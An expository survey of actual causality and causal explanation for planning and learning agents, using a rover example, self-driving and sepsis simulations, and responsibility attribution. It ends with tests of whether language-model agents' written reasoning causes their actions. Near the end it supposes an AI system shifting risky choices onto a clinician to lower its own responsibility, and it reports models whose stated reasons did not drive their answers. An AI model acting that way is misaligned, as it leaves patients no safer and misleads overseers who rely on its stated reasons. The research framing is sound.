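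The three versions of the definition differ in the second condition. The 2001 and 2005 versions let W take values that it did not actually have. If the parcel had been books, the speed would have depended on the floor, so the wet floor is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the glass. These versions also require that the event still happen under the altered W when X has its actual value. Halpern's 2015 version lets W be held only at its actual values. With glass on board, drying the floor would not change the speed, so the wet floor alone is not a cause, and by the same reasoning neither is the glass. The two together are the cause, and each is part of it.

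The stricter 2015 version avoids some odd results. If a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned, the older versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because the drinker would have needed it had there been poison. The 2015 version counts it only as part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

All three versions depend on which variables the model includes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. A model with variables only for the throws and the breakage cannot distinguish the two throws. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle makes the difference clear. Billy's rock did not hit, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause and Billy's is not. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that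 any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful.

The definition can take a lot of computation to apply because the second condition requires a search. Under the older versions, the search can leave each of the other variables alone or set it to any of its values. With 20 other yes-or-no variables, that makes 3^20 combinations, about 3.5 billion. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, review a proof that the problem is NP-complete for yes-or-no variables under the 2001 version, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. They prove that the 2005 version belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder, partly because its safeguard must hold for every subset of W.

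Checking a cause takes less computation under Halpern's 2015 version, and restricting the model can reduce it further. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) studies diagrams of how component failures combine to make a system fail. In fault trees, checking a cause takes only polynomial time under the 2015 version but remains NP-complete under the older two.

Causes can also differ in importance. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues measure this by a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing X alone would change the outcome. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, so each has responsibility 1/6. The wet floor has responsibility 1/2 when the rover also carries glass, and 1 when it does not.

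### Causes inside a planner's calculation

Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, apply the 2005 version to an agent that plans by solving an MDP. Their causal model represents the planner's calculation, so its variables include rewards and probabilities as well as features of the world. The method has four steps:

1. *Build the graph.* For questions about the state, arrows run from each feature of the state to the state, and from there to the action, with the policy fixed. For questions about rewards, transition probabilities or the values of future states, the arrows follow the equation that the planner solves:

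   V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, the sum runs over possible next states s′, T is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, R is the reward, and γ discounts later rewards.
2. *Arrange the graph in layers.* The decision forms the bottom layer, and states further in the future go higher up. Each arrow runs down to the next layer. If the task has no fixed end, the method cuts the graph off after a chosen number of steps, which makes the results approximate.
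3. *Prune it.* Remove every variable that cannot carry an influence from the candidate causes to the decision.
4. *Search upwards.* Find the sets of variables one layer up that cause the decision. Then look for the causes of those sets in the next layer, and continue up to the candidates. Finally, discard any set that contains a smaller sufficient set.

The rover example shows why it helps to ask about different kinds of variable. With the payoffs used earlier, fast driving on a wet floor gains 1 unit but adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of expected slip costs, so the rover drives slowly. The wet floor is the cause among the state features. The cost of a slip is the cause among the rewards, because the rover would drive fast if a slip cost less than 2.5 units. The 50% chance of slipping at speed is the cause among the transition probabilities, because the rover would drive fast if that chance were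 below 20%. These answers depend on the range of alternatives the analyst allows. If slip costs could vary only between 5 and 20 units, the slip cost would no longer count as a cause.

For state features there is a simpler algorithm, MeanRESP, which also scores each cause. It first changes the candidate alone, then tries changing one other feature as well, then two, and stops when some change alters the action. The score is

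ρ = σ / (t(1 + β)),

where β is the number of other features changed, t is the number of settings of those features that the algorithm tries, and σ adds up, over these settings, the fraction of the candidate's possible values that would alter the action. Take the rover that slows down for wet floors or glass. On a wet floor without glass, drying the floor alters the speed, and "dry" is one of two possible values, so ρ = 0.5 / (1 × 1) = 0.5. With glass on board, drying the floor matters only in one of the two settings of the parcel, so ρ = 0.5 / (2 × 2) = 0.125.

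Nashed and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot that travels to one of several goals and may stop for repairs. In one scenario, a repair reduced the robot's reward by 1 unit, and the rewards at two of the goals caused it to turn left. When a repair instead increased its reward by 2 units, the reward at one of those goals stopped being a cause, because the robot could collect the repair reward repeatedly and never visit that goal. An engineer who saw this explanation could trace the behaviour to a badly chosen reward.

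In the user study, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway and ranked seven explanations of what it did. Four came from the causal method, one for each kind of variable, and three came from earlier methods that use heuristics. People liked the causal explanations based on state features and on future values best. A heuristic explanation based on state features came next, ahead of the causal explanations based on rewards and on transition probabilities. The other two heuristic explanations came last. People's preferences therefore depended on the kind of information as well as the method, but when a causal and a heuristic explanation used the same kind of information, people preferred the causal one.

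The study measured which explanations people preferred and did not test whether they understood the car better. The causal explanations also sometimes contained more information. In one example, the heuristic explanation for a lane change to the right gave as the reason only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation also included that a collision in the left lane was 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People may have preferred the extra information even if it had not come from a causal analysis.

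MeanRESP's search time limits its use. In the worst case, this time grows as 2^(2n) for n state features, multiplied by the number of combinations of their values. With ten features, the first factor alone is about a million. Proposed shortcuts include sampling the alternatives, limiting how many other features may change, and keeping only the most influential variables in each layer.

If an agent plans by solving the MDP, the graph describes the calculation that produced its action. A neural network trained by trial and error may not do this calculation, in which case analyzing rewards and probabilities would show only why an ideal planner would have acted that way. The state-feature search applies more widely because it needs only the policy's choices in altered states. If a rover had learned to slow down for yellow signs, the search would pick out the sign rather than the floor, as long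 as the sign was on the list of features.

### Graphs learned from play

Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-drawn graph is a weakness, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* instead learns the graph with independence tests, like those of the PC algorithm. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object that such tests are slow and that tying arrows to actions is uninformative in games with many units. For example, a viewer could learn everything shown by an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" just by watching the game.

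The CausalXRL system starts with features chosen by experts. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, these are the numbers of each type of unit on each side. For every ordered pair of features, the system fits a model that predicts the change in the second from the level of the first, with the remaining features as controls. The model, a sum of many small decision trees, produces multiple estimates of the effect of raising the first feature by one standard deviation. The system draws an arrow from the first feature to the second if at least 97.5% of these estimates have the same sign. A *global* graph summarizes all the recorded games, and a *local* graph gives the estimated effects in one game state. In one state, the local graph linked more blue barracks to more blue ranged units, and more blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed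 a red heavy unit.

These arrows are causal only if the features include every common cause. Zhang and colleagues assume that they do, but unit counts don't include the units' positions. A player with units near the enemy base may build more ranged units and also destroy more enemy units, so the system could draw an arrow between the two even if neither affected the other.

To check whether the local graphs match the agents' behaviour, Zhang and colleagues used them to predict actions in four environments.

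| Environment | Linear model, % correct | Decision tree, % correct | CausalXRL, % correct | Time to learn graph with PC, seconds | Time with CausalXRL, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander (landing a craft) | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 23.2 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 20.9 | 0.5 |

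CausalXRL is much faster than PC and usually predicts better than the simple models. But it predicts with a sum of many trees, which is more flexible than a straight line or a single tree, so its higher accuracy may not come from the causal graph. A fairer test would compare it with the same sum of trees given all the features and no graph.

Eight experienced strategy game players also predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS. They were right in 8 of 8 cases with the local graphs and in 4 of 8 in the comparison condition, which gave them scores for each feature's influence and let them look back at earlier states. The difference is only four answers, and Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. They also describe their graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour that do not recover its internal reasoning.

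### Causes of success over a whole episode

Developers often want to know why a policy succeeds or fails in general, rather than why it took a particular action. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question by compressing an entire episode into a causal model with two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y.

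The method runs the trained policy many times, adding a small random shift to each action before it takes effect. It then learns a function τ that turns all the states and actions of an episode into the single number Z, and a function ω that turns all the shifts into a single intervention on Z. The aim is *interventional consistency*, which means that shifting the real actions and then summarizing the episode gives the same distribution of Z and Y as intervening on Z in the small model. Training minimizes the average mismatch between these two distributions. Because τ is a sum of separate terms for each variable at each time step, developers can plot it to see which values at which moments raise or lower the reward.

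Like the coin toss that set the rover's speed, the random shifts rule out confounding. They also limit the method to settings where a developer can safely disturb the agent, such as a simulator.

Kekić and colleagues prove that an exactly consistent summary, if one exists, is unique apart from its scale and zero point, under assumptions that include additive noise and a non-zero effect of Z on Y. They also prove that exact summaries exist only for a specially constructed family of systems. For a real robot the summary will usually be approximate, so the uniqueness result does not strictly apply.

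The experiments still revealed faults that a developer could confirm. One policy for swinging a pendulum upright did better clockwise than counterclockwise, although the task is symmetrical and the starting positions were random. Another let the pendulum tip over at the top, and τ and ω correctly indicated that more torque in the negative direction would prevent this. For a simulated table-tennis robot, the summary associated low rewards with swinging too early and with balls that bounced near the net or travelled towards the table's outer edge. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern.

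### Explaining the policy's own computation

An accurate model of the environment can omit the policy entirely. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained a network to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and the action. They defined the importance of feature i as the average size of ∂s′/∂s_i, which measures how much the next state changes when that feature changes slightly. In CartPole, the most important feature was the pole's angle, as physics would suggest. Across two tasks, the predictions correlated with the true next states at about 0.997.

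The formula measures how the world responds and does not include the policy, so an agent that watched the pole and one that ignored it would get the same scores for the same states and actions. The main evidence for the method is that its scores varied 82% less across similar states than random scores did. This is a weak baseline, since random scores vary by design. Giving every feature the same fixed score would explain nothing, but it would do better on this test because the scores would not vary at all.

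Explaining the policy requires intervening on what it computes. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, using concepts people can recognize, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft. They warn that a concept can be active in a network without affecting its output. For example, a self-driving car's network might register "passenger pickup" while something else determines what the car does.

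Their system, CCW-Net, keeps most of a trained network and replaces its final stage. The new stage represents each concept as a separate list of numbers, M_j, and computes the output h(M) from these lists alone. Setting a list to zero removes the concept, so one can measure its effect directly. Besides training the system to do the task and recognize the concepts, Rountree and colleagues train it to meet three conditions:

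- *Necessity:* making an absent concept appear present should not change the output.
- *Sufficiency:* the separate effects of the concepts that are present, added to the output with no concepts, h(0), should give the output that an expert would choose.
- *Independence:* the separate effects of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect, h(M) − h(0).

Suppose a rover built this way carries glass over a wet floor. The effects of "glass" and "wet floor" must add up to a single slowdown. An optional condition requires each concept present to have at least an equal share of the joint effect, which would give each of them half. Training therefore determines how the credit is divided in a case where the "but for" test finds no cause. The division is accurate for the new final stage, because the training created it, but it may not hold for the original network, which could have slowed down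 for the glass alone.

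## Explaining by replaying the past with something changed

Busy traffic is hard to represent as a causal graph because which vehicles influence one another changes from second to second. But a self-driving car usually has a simulator that predicts how traffic may develop before the car chooses a manoeuvre. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang et al., 2024) uses such a simulator in place of a graph. Its system, CEMA, goes back to a moment before the action being explained, simulates many ways events could have continued, and checks what tends to accompany the action.

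### From a lane change to an explanation

In the main example, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the car moves to the left lane. A passenger asks why. CEMA finds an answer in five steps:

1. *Roll back.* Return to a recorded moment at which the car had not yet changed lanes.
2. *Simulate.* Run 100 continuations from that moment. In each one, the simulator draws a destination and a route for every other vehicle, using the car's own predictions, and the car plans its drive.
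3. *Record.* Note whether the car changed lanes, what the other vehicles did, and how the car scored on each component of its reward. The components are journey time, collisions, reaching the destination, and forward and sideways acceleration.
4. *Find the purpose.* Average each reward component over the continuations with a lane change, and subtract its average over those without one. The component with the largest difference is the main purpose of the action.
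5. *Find the outside causes.* Describe the vehicles with yes-or-no features, such as "slower than us" or "turns right". Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these features whether the car changes lanes, and rank the features by their weights.

For the last step, CEMA rolls back further, to the start of the car's previous action. It also fits separate regressions to the periods before and after the lane change begins, because a feature could make the action more likely in one period and less likely in the other.

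The ranking is based on a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas. According to the theory, people imagine alternatives close to what happened and judge a feature to be an important cause if the outcome occurs when the feature is present but not when it is absent (as described in Gyevnar, 2024, *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations*).

In the lane-change case, CEMA's first answer was "It will decrease the time to goal." When the passenger asked why, it replied that the other vehicle would be slower than the car. When asked why again, it replied that the other vehicle would decelerate and turn right. The passenger also asked what would have happened if the other vehicle had not changed lanes earlier, and CEMA replied that the car would have gone straight on.

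The passenger was imaginary, and Gyevnar and colleagues coded each question by hand. A rule-based program turned the selected causes into sentences. A 2025 follow-up, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, combines this kind of simulation with language models.

The car must act differently in some of the simulations so that there is something to compare. The car's planner gives some possible destinations almost no probability, so CEMA adds 0.1 to the probability of each option and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a vehicle had two possible destinations with probabilities 1 and 0, these would become 0.92 and 0.08, and about eight of the 100 continuations would show the second destination.

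### Tests and user study

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four driving scenarios: the lane change, a right turn at a junction, a roundabout, and a merge into a queue of traffic. The causes it identified agreed with expert explanations in all four. But the experts were the planner's developers, and two of them also worked on CEMA, so the agreement is not an independent check. In an enlarged version of the lane-change scenario, with 20 vehicles and 180 features, CEMA identified the same main causes. Its rankings of causes also changed little when it used far fewer than 100 simulations or less accurate predictions of the other vehicles.

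In the user study, 54 people watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scenario, they saw ten drawn at random from a pool of five CEMA explanations and the 25 best-rated human ones. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3. The human ones averaged 0.16 points lower, a difference Gyevnar and colleagues report as not significant. When participants could not see which explanations came from CEMA, the difference was 0.22 points, which was significant. People therefore liked CEMA's explanations about as much as the best-rated ones written by other non-experts.

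Half of the 200 people rated their trust in the car before reading any explanations and half afterwards. Trust was low, at about 1.5, and it was 0.11 points higher in the group that had read the explanations. Most of the explanations that group read came from humans, so the difference does not show that CEMA's explanations increased trust. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted the car more, but this could be because some people like self-driving cars more than others do.

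### Does correlation across simulations show causation?

CEMA ranks causes by correlation, and whether a correlation indicates a cause depends on how the simulator generates the alternatives. The simulator picks each vehicle's destination at random, much as a coin toss set the rover's speed in the experiment described earlier. If the car changes lanes more often when the vehicle ahead is assigned a destination to the right, that destination must have influenced the car, at least in the simulation.

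But CEMA's features describe what the other vehicles do, and a vehicle that turns right also slows down. Even if the car responded only to slow traffic, "turns right" would also predict its lane changes. If the two features always occurred together, the regression couldn't determine how to divide the weight between them. The cleaners' yellow signs pose the same problem for explaining the rover's behavior. If every wet floor has a sign, no number of ordinary simulations would show whether the rover slows down for the sign or for the water. Simulating a sign on a dry floor would show this, but that is an intervention, and CEMA only samples. Even for a "what if" question, it searches for a simulation in which the other vehicle happened to behave as the passenger described.

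Once the action has begun, it can also influence the other vehicles. If the simulated vehicles react to the car, one may brake because the car has pulled out in front of it, and CEMA could then list the braking as a cause of the lane change.

The comparison of rewards has a different weakness, which is that the car's planner chooses the action in the simulations. Gyevnar and colleagues model the comparison on randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Suppose a rover chooses its speed as its former drivers did and slows down on a wet floor. If the replay starts before the floor's condition is settled, the rover would slip in 7.2% of the slow simulations and 6.2% of the fast ones, so the explanation would wrongly be that slowing down makes slips more likely. If the replay starts with the rover already on the wet floor, the rates are 10% and 50%, and the explanation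 is correctly that slowing down makes slips less likely. CEMA starts this comparison just before the action, which prevents the error for anything already settled by then.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Raising trust helps only people who trusted the car too little. Several participants commented that they would prefer more cautious driving, and they may have been right. CEMA's explanation that a manoeuvre would not cause a collision relies on the same predictions the car used to plan it. If those predictions omit a cyclist, the decision and the explanation will both be wrong, and the passenger may find the explanation as convincing as a correct one.

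Gyevnar (2024), CEMA's lead author, accepts this point in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, writing that the goal is for people to know when to trust a system and when not to, and that CEMA does not yet sufficiently address this goal. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of confidence or understanding reveal only users' opinions. They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as debugging an agent or working alongside it. For the self-driving car, a study could include some manoeuvres based on faulty predictions and count how often passengers object to those and accept the sound ones. If explanations made passengers accept both kinds more often, they would raise trust without making anyone safer.

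### Fresh samples and true counterfactuals

CEMA keeps everything that happened before the rollback point and resamples everything after it. A true counterfactual also keeps the later noise, as far as it can be inferred from what happened. For the rover that drove fast on a wet floor and slipped, resampling at the slow speed gives a 0.9 chance of staying upright, compared with the 0.8 calculated earlier from the inferred noise.

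The right calculation depends on the question. Fresh samples are suitable for explaining why the car changed lanes, because a decision cannot depend on chance events that come after it. An investigator who wants to know whether driving slowly would have prevented this particular slip needs the counterfactual.

To compute one, the investigator needs a rule for how noise produces outcomes. The rover's rule was a single threshold, but an MDP can have many possible next states. One option is to give each outcome a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, as long as its probability, and let a random number pick the outcome. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the result then depends on the order of the stretches. In their example, four outcomes have these probabilities:

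| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred, so the random number lay between 0.25 and 0.5. The alternative action would have led to outcome 3 if the stretches were in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and to outcome 4 if they were in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders produce the same probabilities, so no one could tell from data which order is correct.

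Outcome 3 is a strange answer here, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. If outcome i occurred, a different action could have led to outcome j instead only if that action increases the ratio of j's probability to i's.

### The Gumbel-max model

The Gumbel-max model is a rule that satisfies this condition for any number of outcomes. Researchers often use it for counterfactuals in MDPs. It works as follows:

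1. *Score the outcomes.* Give each outcome j the score log p_j + g_j, where p_j is its probability and g_j is a noise term equal to −log(−log u_j), with u_j uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome with the highest score occurs. Each outcome then wins with exactly its probability p_j.
2. *Infer the noise.* Draw many sets of noise terms and keep those for which the observed outcome wins.
3. *Replay.* Keep these noise terms, replace the probabilities with those for the other action, and see which outcome wins now.

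Suppose the noise terms for the rover on the wet floor are 1.5 for slipping and 0.2 for staying upright. At the fast speed, both outcomes have probability 0.5, so the scores are 0.81 and −0.49, and the rover slips. At the slow speed, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, so the scores are −0.80 and 0.09, and the rover stays upright. If the noise term for slipping were 3 instead of 1.5, the slow rover would slip too. In 80% of the draws where the fast rover slips, the slow one stays upright, so with two outcomes the model agrees with the single threshold.

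To replay a whole episode, one repeats these steps at every transition. Oberst and Sontag used such replays to find errors in a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients treated under a near-optimal physician policy, then trained a new policy on the records with glucose levels and diabetes status removed. The new policy scored higher than the physician policy on two standard evaluation methods, although it was much worse.

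The counterfactual replays were just as optimistic on average, because they used the same faulty model. However, they also showed which patients accounted for the supposed improvement. According to the model, about 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. For one of them, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had learned that patients with three normal vital signs usually go home soon after treatment stops, and it had no information about the fourth, glucose. A doctor with the patient's chart could notice this mistake, so the replays helped reveal a reason to distrust the policy even though their predictions were wrong.

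### What the rover's slip rates leave open

The Gumbel-max model is only one of many that fit the same transition probabilities. Even for the rover, with two speeds and two outcomes, the slip rates of 50% and 10% on wet floors do not determine whether driving slowly would have prevented a slip. They leave open how often the same trip would end in a slip at both speeds:

| Relation between the noise at the two speeds | Wet-floor trips that would end in a slip at either speed | Chance that driving slowly would have prevented an observed fast slip |
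|---|---|---|
| Shared: any conditions that make a slow rover slip also make a fast one slip | 10% | 0.8 |
| Independent | 5% | 0.9 |
| Opposed: a slow rover slips only where a fast one would not | 0% | 1.0 |

The third column is 1 − (second column / 50%). Values between those in the table are also possible, but none can be below 0.8, because a slow rover slips on only 10% of wet-floor trips. Shared noise seems the most natural assumption if slick patches cause all the slips. Opposed noise would be right if a fast rover glided over the small patches where a slow one loses its grip. An experiment that set the speed at random would measure the 50% and the 10% more precisely, but it would not show which row is correct.

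The uncertainty grows over a sequence of events. If the rover slipped on three separate wet-floor trips, the chance that driving slowly would have prevented all three slips is 0.51 (0.8³) with shared noise and 1 with opposed noise.

### Bounds instead of a noise model

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of possible answers instead of choosing one noise model. Let q be the probability of the observed outcome under the action taken, and p the probability of some outcome under the alternative. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

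max(0, (p + q − 1) / q) and min(1, p / q).

For a slip at the slow speed, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, so the range is 0 to 0.2. The chance that driving slowly would have prevented the slip is therefore between 0.8 and 1.

A direct search over all noise models would be impractical because it needs a separate noise value for every way of assigning a next state to each state-action pair. An MDP with just ten states and two actions would need 10²⁰ values. Lally and colleagues prove that for MDPs without hidden confounders, the search always reduces to short formulas like the one above.

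These ranges can be too wide to be useful, so the method normally adds two assumptions, counterfactual stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. Monotonicity requires that observing an outcome does not make it less likely in the counterfactual, and that an outcome that could have occurred but did not does not become more likely. The Gumbel-max model can violate the second condition. In a small example from Lally and colleagues, it raises the probability of a state from 0.6 to 0.65 even though the agent could have reached that state and did not.

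For the rover, monotonicity means that a slow slip must have a counterfactual probability of at least 0.1, its ordinary rate. This narrows the answer to between 0.8 (shared noise) and 0.9 (independent noise). Stability does not narrow it further, because the method applies stability only to the transition that occurred. If the method also applied it to trips where the fast rover stayed upright, a slow rover could never slip on those trips, and the answer would be exactly 0.8.

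Lally and colleagues use the bounds to compute the policy with the best guaranteed counterfactual reward. They compared it with the Gumbel-max policy in five simulated environments, scoring each policy under the least favourable causal model that fitted the data and the assumptions. Their policy scored higher in all five, for example 37 against 3 in Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice. It was designed to maximize this score, so it could not have scored lower, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on the choice of noise model. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better on average, including after one disastrous episode in the sepsis simulator. Computing the bounds was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

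The formulas assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Lally and colleagues (2026) replace each probability with a confidence interval estimated from data. If the wet-floor slip rate estimated from the rover's logs were between 40% and 60% for fast driving and between 7% and 14% for slow driving, the chance that driving slowly would have prevented the slip could be as low as 1 − 0.14/0.40 = 0.65.

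More data narrows the bounds on a policy's value only up to a point. In a simulated grid world where the true value was 333, the bounds averaged 183 and 398 with 10,000 recorded paths, and 241 and 389 with a million. With the exact probabilities, they were still 249 and 387. The remaining gap comes from not knowing the noise model, and more records of the same kind cannot close it.

The 2026 method also finds the smallest number of action changes that would have guaranteed a given expected reward. These changes are similar to the actual causes discussed earlier, but more conservative. In one grid-world episode, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire on most counterfactual paths but would never have brought it to the goal. Changing two would have brought it to the goal on over 60% of paths. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of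 changes needed, so an operator who relied on it might correct too few actions.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

When several agents act in turn, changing one action in a replay also changes how the others react. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates the action's effect through these reactions from its effect through the environment. In the paper's main example, an AI system recommends a treatment for a simulated sepsis patient at each step, and a clinician accepts or overrides it.

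In one episode, the treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician had followed the AI's recommendation to put the patient on mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had given drugs that raise blood pressure instead, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. To divide up this effect, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the actual episode with two replays, both of which keep the noise inferred from it:

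| Treatment at step 10 | Later actions of the clinician and the AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they were | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after the drugs | 0.374 |
| Drugs | As they would have been after the drugs | 0.82 |

The step from 0 to 0.374, which is 45.6% of the total, runs through the two agents' reactions. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, runs through the patient's condition.

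The two parts always add up to the total, whatever the order of the steps, but the order can change their sizes. One could instead change the treatment first while keeping the later actions as they were, and then change those actions. This could split the total differently, because a later action may help only after a particular treatment. A grid-world experiment in the paper confirmed that the effect through the environment can differ between the two orders.

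Dividing the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI requires measuring the effect of each agent's reactions alone. An earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023), defines this quantity. To measure the clinician's part, one keeps the original treatment and the AI's original later actions, but replaces the clinician's later actions with those from the replay in which everyone reacted.

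Holding the AI's later actions fixed and seeing how the clinician responds is simpler, but can miss the clinician's part entirely. Suppose the changed action is a recommendation by the AI, and the clinician ignores recommendations but takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. If the AI's later actions are held fixed, the patient's condition is the same as it originally was, so the clinician acts the same way and the measured effect is zero. In the full replay, the AI's later actions can also change, which could alter the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's response.

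The separate effects of the two agents generally do not add up to their joint effect. In tests on 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulator, the discrepancy was as large as 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over all possible orders of including the agents. With two agents, an agent's share is half of its effect alone plus half of what it adds to the other agent's effect. In the patient's case, the AI's share is about 0.217 and the clinician's is about 0.157. Separate effects of 0.15 for the AI and 0.09 for the clinician, for example, would produce these shares.

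The method also takes the part of the effect that passes through the patient's condition and divides it among the time steps. Each step's share is based on how much knowing the noise at that step would reduce uncertainty about this part of the effect. Step 13 received almost all of it, so an investigator with limited time could focus on what would have happened to the patient at that step.

These figures depend on an assumption about noise, as the rover's 0.8 did. Triantafyllou and colleagues order the possible outcomes and assume that a higher noise value never leads to a lower outcome. This is the same construction as the stretches of an interval, where a different order can give a different counterfactual. They acknowledge that real systems often violate such assumptions and suggest using bounds instead, which takes more computing time.

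A causal share also differs from blame, which depends on what an agent could have foreseen. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician should have foreseen how the treatment would affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system would react. Leaving out the AI's share reduces the clinician's blame for the choice at step 10 to 73.5% of the total. There would be less reason to leave that share out if the clinician had worked with the same system for years.

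Another approach counts actions instead of measuring effects. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) describes a measure that divides the number of an agent's actions in an actual cause by the total number of actions that have to change to show that it is a cause. If preventing a failure required changing two of the clinician's actions and one of the AI's, the clinician's degree of responsibility would be 2/3 and the AI's would be 1/3, even if the AI's action had the largest effect.

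Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that a measure of responsibility should also account for whether agents can manipulate their own degree of responsibility, which matters for agents that plan ahead. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, show how to compute stable combinations of strategies for agents that trade off responsibility against expected reward. An AI system that makes this trade-off might leave every risky choice to the clinician, which would reduce its own share of responsibility without making the patient safer.

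## Whether a language-model agent's stated reasons caused its action

A language-model agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. Suppose such an agent chooses the rover's speed. It reads a description of the floor and the parcel, writes "The floor is wet, so driving fast could cause a slip", and chooses the slow speed. That sentence may not explain the choice, because the agent might have chosen the slow speed whatever it had written about the floor.

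A stated reason is *faithful* in the causal sense if changing it changes the action in the way the new reason implies. If someone replaces the rover's sentence with "The floor is dry, so driving fast is safe", a rover whose stated reasons are faithful drives fast.

A model's stated reasoning can agree with its action without having caused it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests for this using tasks in which the written reasoning implies exactly one decision. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a list of six to eight weighted true-or-false criteria, then gives a score. The weaker measure is the share of cases in which the model's score matches the score its list implies. For the stronger measure, the experimenters also flip entries in the list, and the model's score must match the list both before and after the change. A model that judged the student's answer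 directly and ignored its own list could do well on the weaker measure and badly on the stronger one.

### Editing a step and running the agent again

The usual test resembles the replays of simulated driving, except that the experimenter changes a sentence:

1. *Record.* Save a run, including the prompt, each step of reasoning and the action.
2. *Edit.* Rewrite one step, for example so that it claims the opposite.
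3. *Rerun.* Delete everything after that step and let the model continue to a new action.
4. *Compare.* Measure how the action changed. Because the model's output is partly random, this takes several reruns with the edit and several without it.

A language model produces each word from the text before it and a random draw, so if the experimenter has the full text, there can be no hidden confounder, meaning an unrecorded factor that influences both a sentence and the later action.

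Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, writes this test as a structural causal model. Each reasoning step depends on the question, the earlier steps and noise, and the answer depends on the question and all the steps. A second language model rewrites a step by flipping its logic, reversing a fact, negating a premise or swapping cause and effect. If a is the original answer and a* the answer after the edit, the sensitivity score is

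φ = 1 − S(a, a*),

where S is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1. A *violation* occurs when S is above a set threshold even though the edit was strong enough that the answer should have changed.

Khanzadeh applied the test to an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Every edit reversed the logic of the first step, and another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored how similar the answers were.

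| Type of question | Mean similarity of answers | Mean sensitivity φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.671 | 0.329 | 20% |

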